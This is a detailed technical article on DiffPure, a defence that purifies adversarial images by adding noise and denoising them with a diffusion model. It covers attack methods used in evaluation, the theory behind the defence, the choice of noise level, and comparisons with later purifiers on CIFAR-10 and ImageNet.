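# DiffPure: purifying adversarial images with forward noise and a reverse diffusion equation

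## Adversarial examples, purification and diffusion models

DiffPure is a defence for image classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model (a neural network that generates images), and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), a team from NVIDIA and Caltech, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It drew attention because earlier defences that clean the image had done worse under strong attacks than classifiers trained to withstand them. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure did better than such classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. In one of their main tests, the classifier got 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack. Later evaluations with better gradients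 lowered this figure.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Measuring a defence requires a threat model, which specifies the changes the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it with a distance $d$ and a budget $\epsilon$. Given an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, the attacker may submit any valid image $z$ with $d(x,z)\leq\epsilon$, and succeeds if the classifier's top class for $z$ differs from the correct one.

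Two distances are common. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. The l-2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Typical budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l-2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for l-infinity on ImageNet.

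The two CIFAR-10 budgets can be compared by arithmetic (this is not a published result). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colours for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. An l-2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 2.3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l-2 length of about 1.74.

Evaluations report standard accuracy and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended classifier gets right, which matters here because cleaning an image can damage it. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack. This is an upper estimate of true robustness, because a better attack might succeed on images where the stated one failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the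 defender has to show that no attack can work.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the full defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn at test time. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is final, using everything they know about the defence. Adaptive white-box attacks are the standard test for defences such as DiffPure.

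### The attacks used in testing

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic white-box attack. At each iteration it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, moves the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the threat model. For l-infinity budgets the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of attacks that Croce and Hein built because badly tuned attacks kept making defences look stronger than they were. Its STANDARD version, for deterministic defences, has four members: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision; and Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published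 deterministic models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap was larger than ten percentage points for 13 of the models.

The RAND version is for defences with a random component. It keeps only the two forms of PGD and averages 20 gradients at every step. Croce and Hein leave FAB out of this version because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. RAND is the natural choice for DiffPure, which is random, but Nie and colleagues found that STANDARD was sometimes the stronger attack. They ran both and reported the lower robust accuracy.

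The averaging in RAND is an example of Expectation over Transformation (EOT). A random defence gives a different gradient on every run, and any single gradient may be inaccurate, so the attacker averages over several runs. This works because the gradient of an expected loss equals the expected gradient. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly resized and padded its input, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack over so many random choices.

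Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defences that include a step with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the step unchanged in the forward pass and replaces it with a simple differentiable function in the backward pass. For a cleaning step $g$ with $g(x)\approx x$, the replacement is usually the identity, so the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image $g(x)$ and applies it to the uncleaned image $x$.

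StAdv, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moves pixels instead of changing their values. It searches for a field of small displacements that fools the classifier, with a penalty whenever neighbouring pixels move differently, so that the image bends smoothly. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a large l-2 distance although people hardly notice it, and l-infinity and l-2 budgets therefore cover such changes badly. (Readers who compare papers should note that the value 0.05 in the original work is the weight of the smoothness penalty, whereas in the DiffPure tests 0.05 is the bound on the attack.)

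### Adversarial training and the case for purification

The main alternative to cleaning the image is adversarial training, that is, training the classifier itself on adversarial examples. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, the weights $\phi$ of a classifier $g_\phi$ solve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\phi(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

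where $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\mathcal{B}(x)$ the threat model around $x$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD approximates it during training. The method has a good record. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at a major conference in 2018, they broke most of them, but could not push Madry's CIFAR-10 model below the accuracy that its authors had claimed; it stayed at 47%.

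Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it needs new adversarial examples for every weight update. Its protection is also largely limited to the threat model used in training. In figures by Laidlaw and colleagues, reprinted by Nie and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l-infinity attacks keeps 49.0% accuracy under an l-infinity attack, 19.2% under an l-2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv.

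Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to clean each input first. *PurSAMERE* (2026) expresses the aim as a map $\text{Pur}$ with $\text{Pur}(x_{\text{adv}})\approx x$, where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial version of the clean image $x$. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) point out in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* that the purifier is usually trained separately from the classifier and does not necessarily need class labels, so it is less likely than adversarial training to reduce standard accuracy. An operator could put the same purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining either, and because the purifier is trained without attacks, its protection should extend to unanticipated ones.

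That second promise needs a qualification, because whoever tunes the purifier may well make an assumption about the attack, even though the model itself doesn't depend on one. The most important setting is how strongly the purifier alters the image, and the best value depends on how large the perturbation is.

### Purifiers before 2022

Defense-GAN (2018) replaced the input with a close match from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. PixelDefend (2018) used a model that assigns probabilities to pixel values to move the image towards the most probable version within a small ball around it. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups used energy-based models, which give each image an energy $E(x)$ and a density $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a normalising constant. Langevin sampling then moves the attacked image towards lower energy in small noisy steps, typically more than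 1,000. The 2021 purifier of Yoon and colleagues is the closest to DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image, follows a learned score function (the gradient of the log density of noisy images) for a few deterministic steps, and averages the classifier's output over several runs.

Yoon and colleagues found that without the noise, their purifier stopped most attacks but was vulnerable to a strong one that estimated gradients through the whole cleaning process. Noise larger than the perturbation masks it and also makes the image resemble the noisy images the score model was trained on. *PurSAMERE* notes that steps following the score can stall wherever the score is zero, including at saddle points of the density and at false zeros caused by errors in the learned model.

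These purifiers were all hard to attack properly because most of them put a loop in front of the classifier. An exact gradient has to pass back through every iteration, so memory use grows with the number of steps, and gradients can vanish or explode in a long loop as they can in an extremely deep network. Researchers often used black-box attacks or approximate gradients instead, so a purifier could score well because the attack was weak.

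Later attacks showed that several early defences were much less robust than reported. PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and dismissed an attack through the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on JEM-10, an energy-based defence with a reported robust accuracy of 47.6%, and measured 9.92%.

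Defense-GAN held up better, though perhaps only because its search for the closest image its generator can produce is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of the images the generator can produce are adversarial, and a perfect search would return those unchanged. The actual search alters them, and a BPDA attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, succeeded only 45% of the time.

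Yoon and colleagues did not at first put even their short purification loop through the strictest test, an attack using full gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that the original evaluation relied on BPDA, although full gradients were feasible because the purifier takes at most eight steps. Diffusion models take many more steps.

### Diffusion models

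A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Nie and colleagues use a continuous-time version from Song and colleagues (2021), in which time $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, almost pure noise. The forward process is the variance-preserving stochastic differential equation, or VP-SDE:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw.$$

Here $x$ is the image as a long list of numbers and $w$ is a Wiener process, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. In each short interval the first term shrinks the image a little towards zero and the second adds a little Gaussian noise. The noise schedule $\beta(t)$ sets the pace of both. By default it is linear,

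$$\beta(t)=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,t,$$

and rises with time, so an image changes slowly at first and faster later on. By $t=1$ the result is close to a standard Gaussian whatever the starting image was. The name comes from the balance between the two terms: data that start with variance 1 keep variance 1 throughout.

Running the process backwards requires the score function $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of noisy images at time $t$. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which points towards the mean and grows in size with distance from it. There is no such formula for the score of photographs, so a neural network $s_\theta(x,t)$ estimates it. The constant $Z$ that makes energy-based models awkward to train drops out of the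 score, because $\log Z$ does not depend on $x$ and its gradient is therefore zero.

The network trains by denoising score matching. A training step takes a clean image $x$, picks a time $t$, and produces a noisy version $\tilde{x}$. Because the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, the score of $\tilde{x}$ given $x$ has an exact formula, and that formula is the network's target:

$$\min_\theta \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\|\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\log p_{0t}(\tilde{x}\mid x)-s_\theta(\tilde{x},t)\big\|_2^2\Big]\,dt.$$

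The factor $\lambda(t)$ weights the different noise levels, and $p_{0t}(\tilde{x}\mid x)$ is the density of the noisy image given the clean one. In the simpler case where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the image does not shrink, the loss is proportional to $\|\tilde{x}+\sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde{x})-x\|^2$, so adding $\sigma^2$ times the network's output to the noisy image should give the clean one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the network learns to predict an average over them, and this average gives the score of $p_t$. Training uses neither class labels nor adversarial examples.

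With the score in hand, the reverse-time equation turns noise into images:

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}+2\nabla_{\hat{x}}\log p_t(\hat{x})\big]\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

Time runs from 1 down to 0, so $dt$ is negative and cancels the minus sign in front of the bracket. The image grows back to its original scale and moves along the score towards more probable images, while $\bar{w}$, a Wiener process in reversed time, adds fresh noise. With an exact score, the images at each time $t$ would have the same distribution as in the forward process. To generate a new image, one starts from pure Gaussian noise at $t=1$.

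The reverse process can also start partway, from a noisy version of an existing picture. SDEdit, an image-editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2021, adds noise to a rough edit, such as coarse brush strokes, and runs the reverse process until the picture looks realistic. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure follows a similar procedure, and they used the pretrained model from SDEdit's code library for their experiments on faces. Testing DiffPure against a white-box attacker also requires the gradient of the classifier's loss through the whole denoising process, which the earlier work on image editing did not need because it only had to produce the finished picture.

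## The forward step and the choice of noise level

DiffPure first adds noise to the input image. The amount depends only on the diffusion timestep $t^*$, which sets how far the forward process runs. At $t^*=0$ the image is unchanged, and near $t^*=1$ almost nothing of it remains. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that an adversarial perturbation is a small local structure that noise smooths away before it destroys the content of the image.

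The defender does not have to simulate the forward process step by step. The VP-SDE is linear in $x$, so the noisy version of a given image is Gaussian at every time, and two ordinary differential equations give its mean $m$ and the variance $v$ of each value:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,m,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\beta(t)\,(1-v).$$

The mean starts at the attacked image $x_a$ and the variance at zero. Solving both up to $t^*$ gives the formula that Nie and colleagues use:

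$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is freshly drawn standard Gaussian noise, with one number for each colour value. The first term is a slightly faded copy of the attacked image, and the second is noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. The forward step therefore takes one random draw, followed by scaling the two terms and adding them.

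### Worked numbers for CIFAR-10

The paper gives neither the endpoints of the noise schedule $\beta$ nor the scale of the pixel values. The numbers below assume that $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20 and that pixel values run from −1 to 1, both common settings for models of this kind. The first assumption has some indirect support. Nie and colleagues name a pretrained CIFAR-10 DDPM++ model in the instructions published with their code. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* also used a DDPM++ model, with 1,000 steps whose noise variances rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. Multiplying those two variances by 1,000 steps per unit of time gives 0.1 and 20.

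The following calculation uses those assumptions and is not a published result. The integral of $\beta$ up to time $t$ is $0.1t+9.95t^2$. At $t^*=0.1$, the value used against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the integral is 0.1095, so $\alpha\approx0.896$. The image keeps about 95% of its original scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, when colour values run from −1 to 1, so the noise on a typical colour value is about five times as large as the largest change the attacker can make to it.

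This comparison overstates the strength of the defence because it considers each value separately. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 0.063 produces a perturbation about 3.48 long. Gaussian noise is spread equally over all directions, so its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is only 0.32. After the fading, the perturbation shifts the image by about 3.29 in that direction, or ten standard deviations. Someone who knew the exact pattern could therefore still detect it easily, even though the noise hides it at any single pixel.

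### What the first theorem establishes

Nie and colleagues support the forward step with a theorem about two distributions. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images diffused to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of adversarial examples diffused to the same time. The theorem (Theorem 3.1 in their paper) concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero only if they are the same:

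$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\leq 0,$$

with equality only if $p_t=q_t$. Clean and adversarial images become statistically more alike as the noise increases.

The proof uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes when every point in it follows a stochastic differential equation. For the VP-SDE it can be written as

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(h_p\,p_t),\qquad h_p=\tfrac12\beta(t)\nabla\log p_t+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x,$$

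and $q_t$ obeys the same equation with its own score. Nie and colleagues insert both into the time derivative of the divergence and integrate by parts, which requires densities that are smooth and vanish quickly at large distances. Only the difference $h_p-h_q$ survives. The term in $x$ is common to both and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx.$$

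The integral is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two score functions. It cannot be negative, so the KL divergence cannot rise.

The result is correct, but it is a weaker justification for the defence than it may appear, because the proof does not use the fact that $q$ consists of adversarial examples. The theorem applies equally if $p$ consists of cat photographs and $q$ of dog photographs, so it cannot by itself show that noise removes the perturbation before it removes the label.

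It also doesn't give a value for $t^*$. Nie and colleagues infer that there is a smallest $t^*$ at which the divergence falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$, but they don't say what $\varepsilon$ should be or how to compute the divergence for real images.

Finally, the theorem compares whole distributions, whereas a classifier receives one image. Suppose that an observer knows a particular clean image and its adversarial version, which differ by the full l-2 budget of 0.5 (1.0 on the scale from −1 to 1). After diffusion each becomes a Gaussian cloud with the same spread $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, and the centres are $\sqrt{\alpha}$ apart. The total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, is then

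$$TV=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{2\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At $t^*=0.075$, the value used for this budget, $\sqrt\alpha\approx0.969$ and the noise deviation is about 0.248. The distance comes to about 0.95 (again by arithmetic). If the observer received one of the two noisy images at random, they could tell which it was more than 97% of the time.

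The theorem still holds for this pair. The KL divergence is $\alpha/(2(1-\alpha))$, which falls from infinity at $t=0$ to about 7.6 at $t=0.075$ and 0.33 at $t=0.3$. At $t=0.3$ the total variation distance would be about 0.31, but the noise standard deviation would be 0.78, more than three times its value at $t=0.075$.

The 95% figure is not DiffPure's failure rate, because the purifier is not given the two candidates and may discard the remaining trace of the perturbation when it denoises. If it does, that must be due to the reverse step and to how the classifier responds to the result, since the forward step does not erase the trace at these noise levels.

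### The bound on the purified image

A second theorem (Theorem 3.2) concerns the distance between the original clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x(0)$. It assumes that the network's score never exceeds a fixed length, $\|s_\theta(x,t)\|\leq\tfrac12C_s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\|\;\leq\;\|x_a-x\|+C_\delta\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}+C_s\,\gamma.$$

Here $x_a-x$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, and

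$$C_\delta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log\tfrac1\delta}+4\log\tfrac1\delta}$$

depends on the number of colour values $d$ and on $\delta$.

To prove it, Nie and colleagues split the reverse equation into a part without the score and a part with only the score. The part without the score has an exact solution. It scales the noisy image back up by $e^{\gamma}$, which undoes the fading and restores the perturbation to its full size. It also adds more noise. The forward and reverse noise are independent, each with variance $e^{2\gamma}-1$, and together they give the second term of the bound. The third term is the furthest the score could move the image.

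Nie and colleagues use the theorem to argue that $t^*$ must not be too large, and the bound does grow with $t^*$. But the bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where the last two terms vanish and it equals $\|x_a-x\|$, so choosing $t^*$ to minimize the bound would mean not purifying the image at all.

This result arises because the proof treats the score as an additional source of error. In practice the score removes the noise, and any benefit of purification has to come through it. The theorem therefore describes a drawback of noise but not its benefit.

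The bound is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term alone is about 27.7 on the assumptions above, eight times the length of the largest l-infinity perturbation. It is also about half the distance between a uniformly mid-grey image and a pure white one, which is about 55 on the same scale.

Nie and colleagues combine the two theorems into a trade-off, in which the noise must be strong enough to satisfy the first but weak enough to satisfy the second. Their experiments confirm the trade-off, but the theorems can't determine where the balance lies. One concerns a divergence between distributions and the other a distance between two images, and neither involves the classifier, so $t^*$ has to be chosen by experiment.

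### The values used in 2022

The table lists the values of $t^*$ used in the main experiments. The last two columns are calculated by applying the assumed schedule to all three datasets.

| Test | $t^*$ | Scale of the image, $\sqrt\alpha$ | Noise deviation, $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-2 budget 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
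| CIFAR-10, unseen threats (l-infinity, l-2 and StAdv) | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity budget 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces), l-infinity budget 16/255 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.44 and 0.28 | 0.90 and 0.96 |

The larger images got more noise, even on ImageNet, where the attack may change each value by less than on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a large photograph carry much the same information, so the same amount of noise per value hides less of the content.

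On CelebA-HQ, the classifier predicts one attribute of a face, and the effect of added noise on its accuracy depends on the attribute. When Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5, standard accuracy fell only from 93.87% to 93.77% for eyeglasses, but from 89.78% to 87.62% for smiling. Under an attack that combined BPDA and EOT, robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points for eyeglasses and 3.4 for smiling.

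CIFAR-10 had a similar trade-off. When $t^*$ increased from 0.075 to 0.1, standard accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, and robust accuracy under BPDA and EOT rose from 77.43% to 81.40%.

Nie and colleagues also tested a wider range of $t^*$ on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and plotted the results under AutoAttack and StAdv. Standard accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew. Robust accuracy rose and then fell under all three threat models, and the best $t^*$ was different for each.

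The text accompanying this plot gives the best values of $t^*$ as 0.075 for l-infinity, 0.1 for l-2 and 0.15 for StAdv. The first two look swapped, since the main experiments use 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.075 for l-2. According to the same text, stronger perturbations need a larger $t^*$ and the l-2 attack perturbs the images least, so l-2 should have the smallest value.

A defender who sets $t^*$ to 0.075 has therefore tuned the purifier to small l-2 perturbations. The test on unseen threats is fairer in this respect because it uses a single compromise value, 0.125, for all three attacks. Nie and colleagues also tried drawing a new $t^*$ for each image, mainly to add randomness. *Robust Evaluation* points out that there is no proper way to validate such settings in general, because the diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples.

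### A later sweep with a stronger attack

The best value of $t^*$ also depends on the attack used to find it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports a sweep from 30 to 300 forward steps out of 1,000, or $t^*$ from 0.03 to 0.3, which raised the share of noise in the variance, $1-\alpha$, from 0.012 to 0.606. The attack was PGD with 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The purifier and the attacker both used five denoising steps, few enough to compute gradients directly through the whole process.

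Standard accuracy again fell as the number of steps increased. Robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell, so the best $t^*$ was about 0.2, twice the value Nie and colleagues used for this threat model. The same work reports results for two noise levels and two ways of denoising: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which does not. The attacker used the same method as the defender.

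| Denoising method | Robust accuracy at 100 steps | Robust accuracy at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 44.77% | 50.43% |
| DDIM | 37.15% | 51.29% |

DDIM gained more from the extra noise than DDPM did, 14 points compared with fewer than 6. A purifier that starts with little noise and adds none later has very little randomness. Beyond 200 steps, DDIM had higher standard and robust accuracy than DDPM.

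The two sweeps are not directly comparable, since a purifier with five denoising steps differs from DiffPure, which takes roughly 100 at $t^*=0.1$. The choice of attack alone doesn't explain the gap. *Robust Evaluation* found that AutoAttack became weaker relative to PGD as the noise increased, so a sweep with AutoAttack should favour larger values of $t^*$, but the sweep by Nie and colleagues favoured smaller ones. The two curves still have the same shape, because too little noise leaves the classifier exposed to the attack and too much destroys the image.

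The effect of the noise level on robust accuracy can change with the classifier. *Robust Evaluation* also put the purifier in front of adversarially trained classifiers, and there purification lowered robust accuracy, more so with more forward steps. One classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy without purification, 58.24% with 100 forward steps and 52.97% with 200. Another fell from 55.32% without purification to 54.02% with 100 steps and 51.52% with 200. An operator who already has a robust classifier may do best with $t^*=0$.

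For ordinary classifiers, the same work proposes spreading the noise over several rounds of purification. On CIFAR-10 its schedule has, in order, four rounds of 30 forward steps, two of 50 and two of 125, with full denoising after each round. The early rounds add little noise, so each changes the image only slightly. Averaging the output of ten such runs gave 55.82% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure under the same type of attack.

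### Much more noise with a pull towards the input

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) raises the noise much further and adds a correction to keep the picture recognisable. It uses EDM, a different family of diffusion models that adds noise without fading the image. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16. DiffPure's noise at $t^*=0.1$ corresponds to about 0.34 after dividing by $\sqrt\alpha$ to account for the fading, so NADD's is about 47 times as high (calculated here, assuming both models use pixel values from −1 to 1). On ImageNet, NADD's standard deviation is 2, against about 0.52 for DiffPure.

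Denoising from such a level would normally produce a different plausible picture. The correction therefore pulls the image back towards the input during the reverse process. Pulling it all the way would restore the perturbation too. An earlier purifier, GDMP, had this problem. In *Robust Evaluation*, its robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance towards the input and 24.06% with it. Nguyen and colleagues instead aim at a random point a small distance from the input (between 0.75 and 1.0 in their main settings), in a region they call a ring. They also add fresh noise during the reverse process.

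At each reverse step, the update is a weighted mixture of the diffusion model's own step and a step to the target. The weight is

$$w_i=\left(\frac{t_i-t_1}{t_N}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $t_i$ is the current noise level, $t_1$ the lowest and $t_N$ the highest, and $\beta$ is here an exponent of 0.01 or 0.03, not the noise schedule. Below a chosen level the correction stops, and the diffusion model finishes alone. On CIFAR-10 this level is 0.585 for l-infinity attacks and 0.434 for l-2.

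It is unclear from the formulas how much the initial noise contributes. The exponent is so small that the weight is still about 0.87 when the noise level has dropped to a hundredth of its maximum. In the printed update, a weight of 0.87 moves the image 87% of the way to the target in one step, apart from the diffusion model's own contribution. Two such steps would leave less than 2% of the original distance. If the implementation follows the printed formula, little of the initial noise can remain when the correction stops.

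The noise level at which the correction stops then plays much of the role that $t^*$ plays in DiffPure. The experiments fit this reading. When Nguyen and colleagues never stopped the correction, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it earlier, at a higher noise level, improved robustness against l-infinity attacks but lowered standard accuracy, which is the familiar trade-off. As in DiffPure, the chosen levels differ between threat models, and they are only about 1.7 times DiffPure's corresponding noise levels of 0.34 and 0.26.

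When Nguyen and colleagues varied the initial noise from 0.5 to 32 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose until the noise reached 16 and then declined, more clearly for l-infinity attacks than for l-2 attacks. Standard accuracy changed little.

The gains over earlier purifiers depend on the threat model. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. The figures for DiffPure and the eight-round schedule come from *Robust Evaluation*.

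| Defence | l-infinity, PGD | l-infinity, AutoAttack | l-2, PGD | l-2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% | 79.45% | 81.70% |
| Eight-round schedule | 55.82% | 70.47% | 83.59% | 86.48% |
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 85.30% | 81.03% |

Against l-infinity attacks, NADD is ahead by 3.7 points under PGD, the stronger of the two attacks. (The text of *NADD* gives the gain as 3.16 points, which does not match its table.) Against l-2 attacks, NADD falls behind if each defence is judged by the lower of its two results, as it should be, with 81.03% against 83.59% for the eight-round schedule. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, NADD's lower result of 82.15% is also slightly below DiffPure's 82.97%.

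On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy, against 42.15% for the eight-round schedule and 38.71% for DiffPure. They label these as AutoAttack results, but the two older figures match the PGD results in *Robust Evaluation*, so the attacks may have differed. Standard accuracy also rose, from 70.74% for the eight-round schedule to 76.23%. Nguyen and colleagues also used a new diffusion model, and part of both gains may come from it being a better model.

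NADD's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about 1.1 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for the eight-round schedule. It needs at most 38 noise levels, so an attacker can compute full gradients instead of approximating them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against the correction and leave them to future work.

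## The reverse step and its solver

The forward step leaves DiffPure with a noisy image $x(t^*)$. To remove the noise, DiffPure runs the reverse-time equation from $t^*$ down to 0, with the network's estimate $s_\theta$ in place of the true score:

$$d\hat{x}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}+2s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big]\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w},\qquad \hat{x}(t^*)=x(t^*).$$

The term in front of $dt$ is the drift, and the factor $\sqrt{\beta(t)}$ is the diffusion coefficient. The reverse equation, unlike the forward one, has no exact solution because its score comes from a neural network, so DiffPure solves it numerically in many small steps.

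### One update and the whole procedure

Nie and colleagues use the Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest solver for stochastic differential equations. It treats the drift and the diffusion coefficient as constant over a short interval $h$. One update takes the image from time $t$ to time $t-h$:

$$\hat{x}_{t-h}=\hat{x}_t+\tfrac{h}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}_t+2s_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t)\big]+\sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;z.$$

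Here $z$ is freshly drawn standard Gaussian noise, and the sign in front of the bracket is positive because time runs backwards. The complete defence is then:

1. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and set $\hat{x}=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$.
2. Set $t=t^*$.
3. Evaluate the network at $(\hat{x},t)$, draw new noise $z$ and apply the update.
4. Reduce $t$ by $h$, and go back to item 3 if $t$ is still above 0.
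5. Pass $\hat{x}$ to the classifier and return the class it chooses.

Each update evaluates the network once. The step size is 0.001, so $t^*=0.1$ takes about 100 evaluations, the ImageNet setting of 0.15 takes 150, and the settings for faces take 400 or 500. Nie and colleagues also tried a step size of 0.0001 and found that robust accuracy barely changed.

With the noise schedule assumed earlier ($\beta$ from 0.1 to 20, pixel values from −1 to 1), a single update at $t=0.1$ enlarges the image by about 0.1% and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.046. The score moves a typical colour value by about 0.0065, a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. The image still becomes cleaner because successive corrections point in similar directions, while the random noise partly cancels out. $\beta$ falls with $t$, so the last update adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.011,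 or about 1.4 of the 255 brightness steps.

### Pretrained models and separate training

Nie and colleagues used existing diffusion models rather than training their own. The instructions for their published code list these models together with the classifiers, which are also pretrained.

| Dataset | Diffusion model | Classifiers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Score SDE (a DDPM++ network trained in continuous time) | ResNet-50, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-70-16 |
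| ImageNet | Guided Diffusion, 256 × 256 pixels, unconditional | ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2, DeiT-S |
| CelebA-HQ | DDPM | Classifiers for single attributes of a face |

"Unconditional" means the model generates images without a class label as input. This matters for a defence because the label is unknown until the classifier predicts it.

The diffusion model and the classifier need no joint training because the first only passes an image to the second. The diffusion model is trained without a classifier, and its output has the same format as its input, so any image classifier can accept it. If the purifier works well, the output also looks like the photographs the classifier was trained on. On ImageNet, the same diffusion model purified images for two convolutional networks and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

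The fit is not perfect, because the diffusion model cannot learn which details a particular classifier relies on. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured a standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 97.02% for an undefended WideResNet-70-16 and 92.5% for the same classifier with a five-step version of DiffPure.

### A Gaussian example

Nie and colleagues check numerical gradients against a case in which every quantity has a formula. This case also helps to explain which perturbations the reverse step removes.

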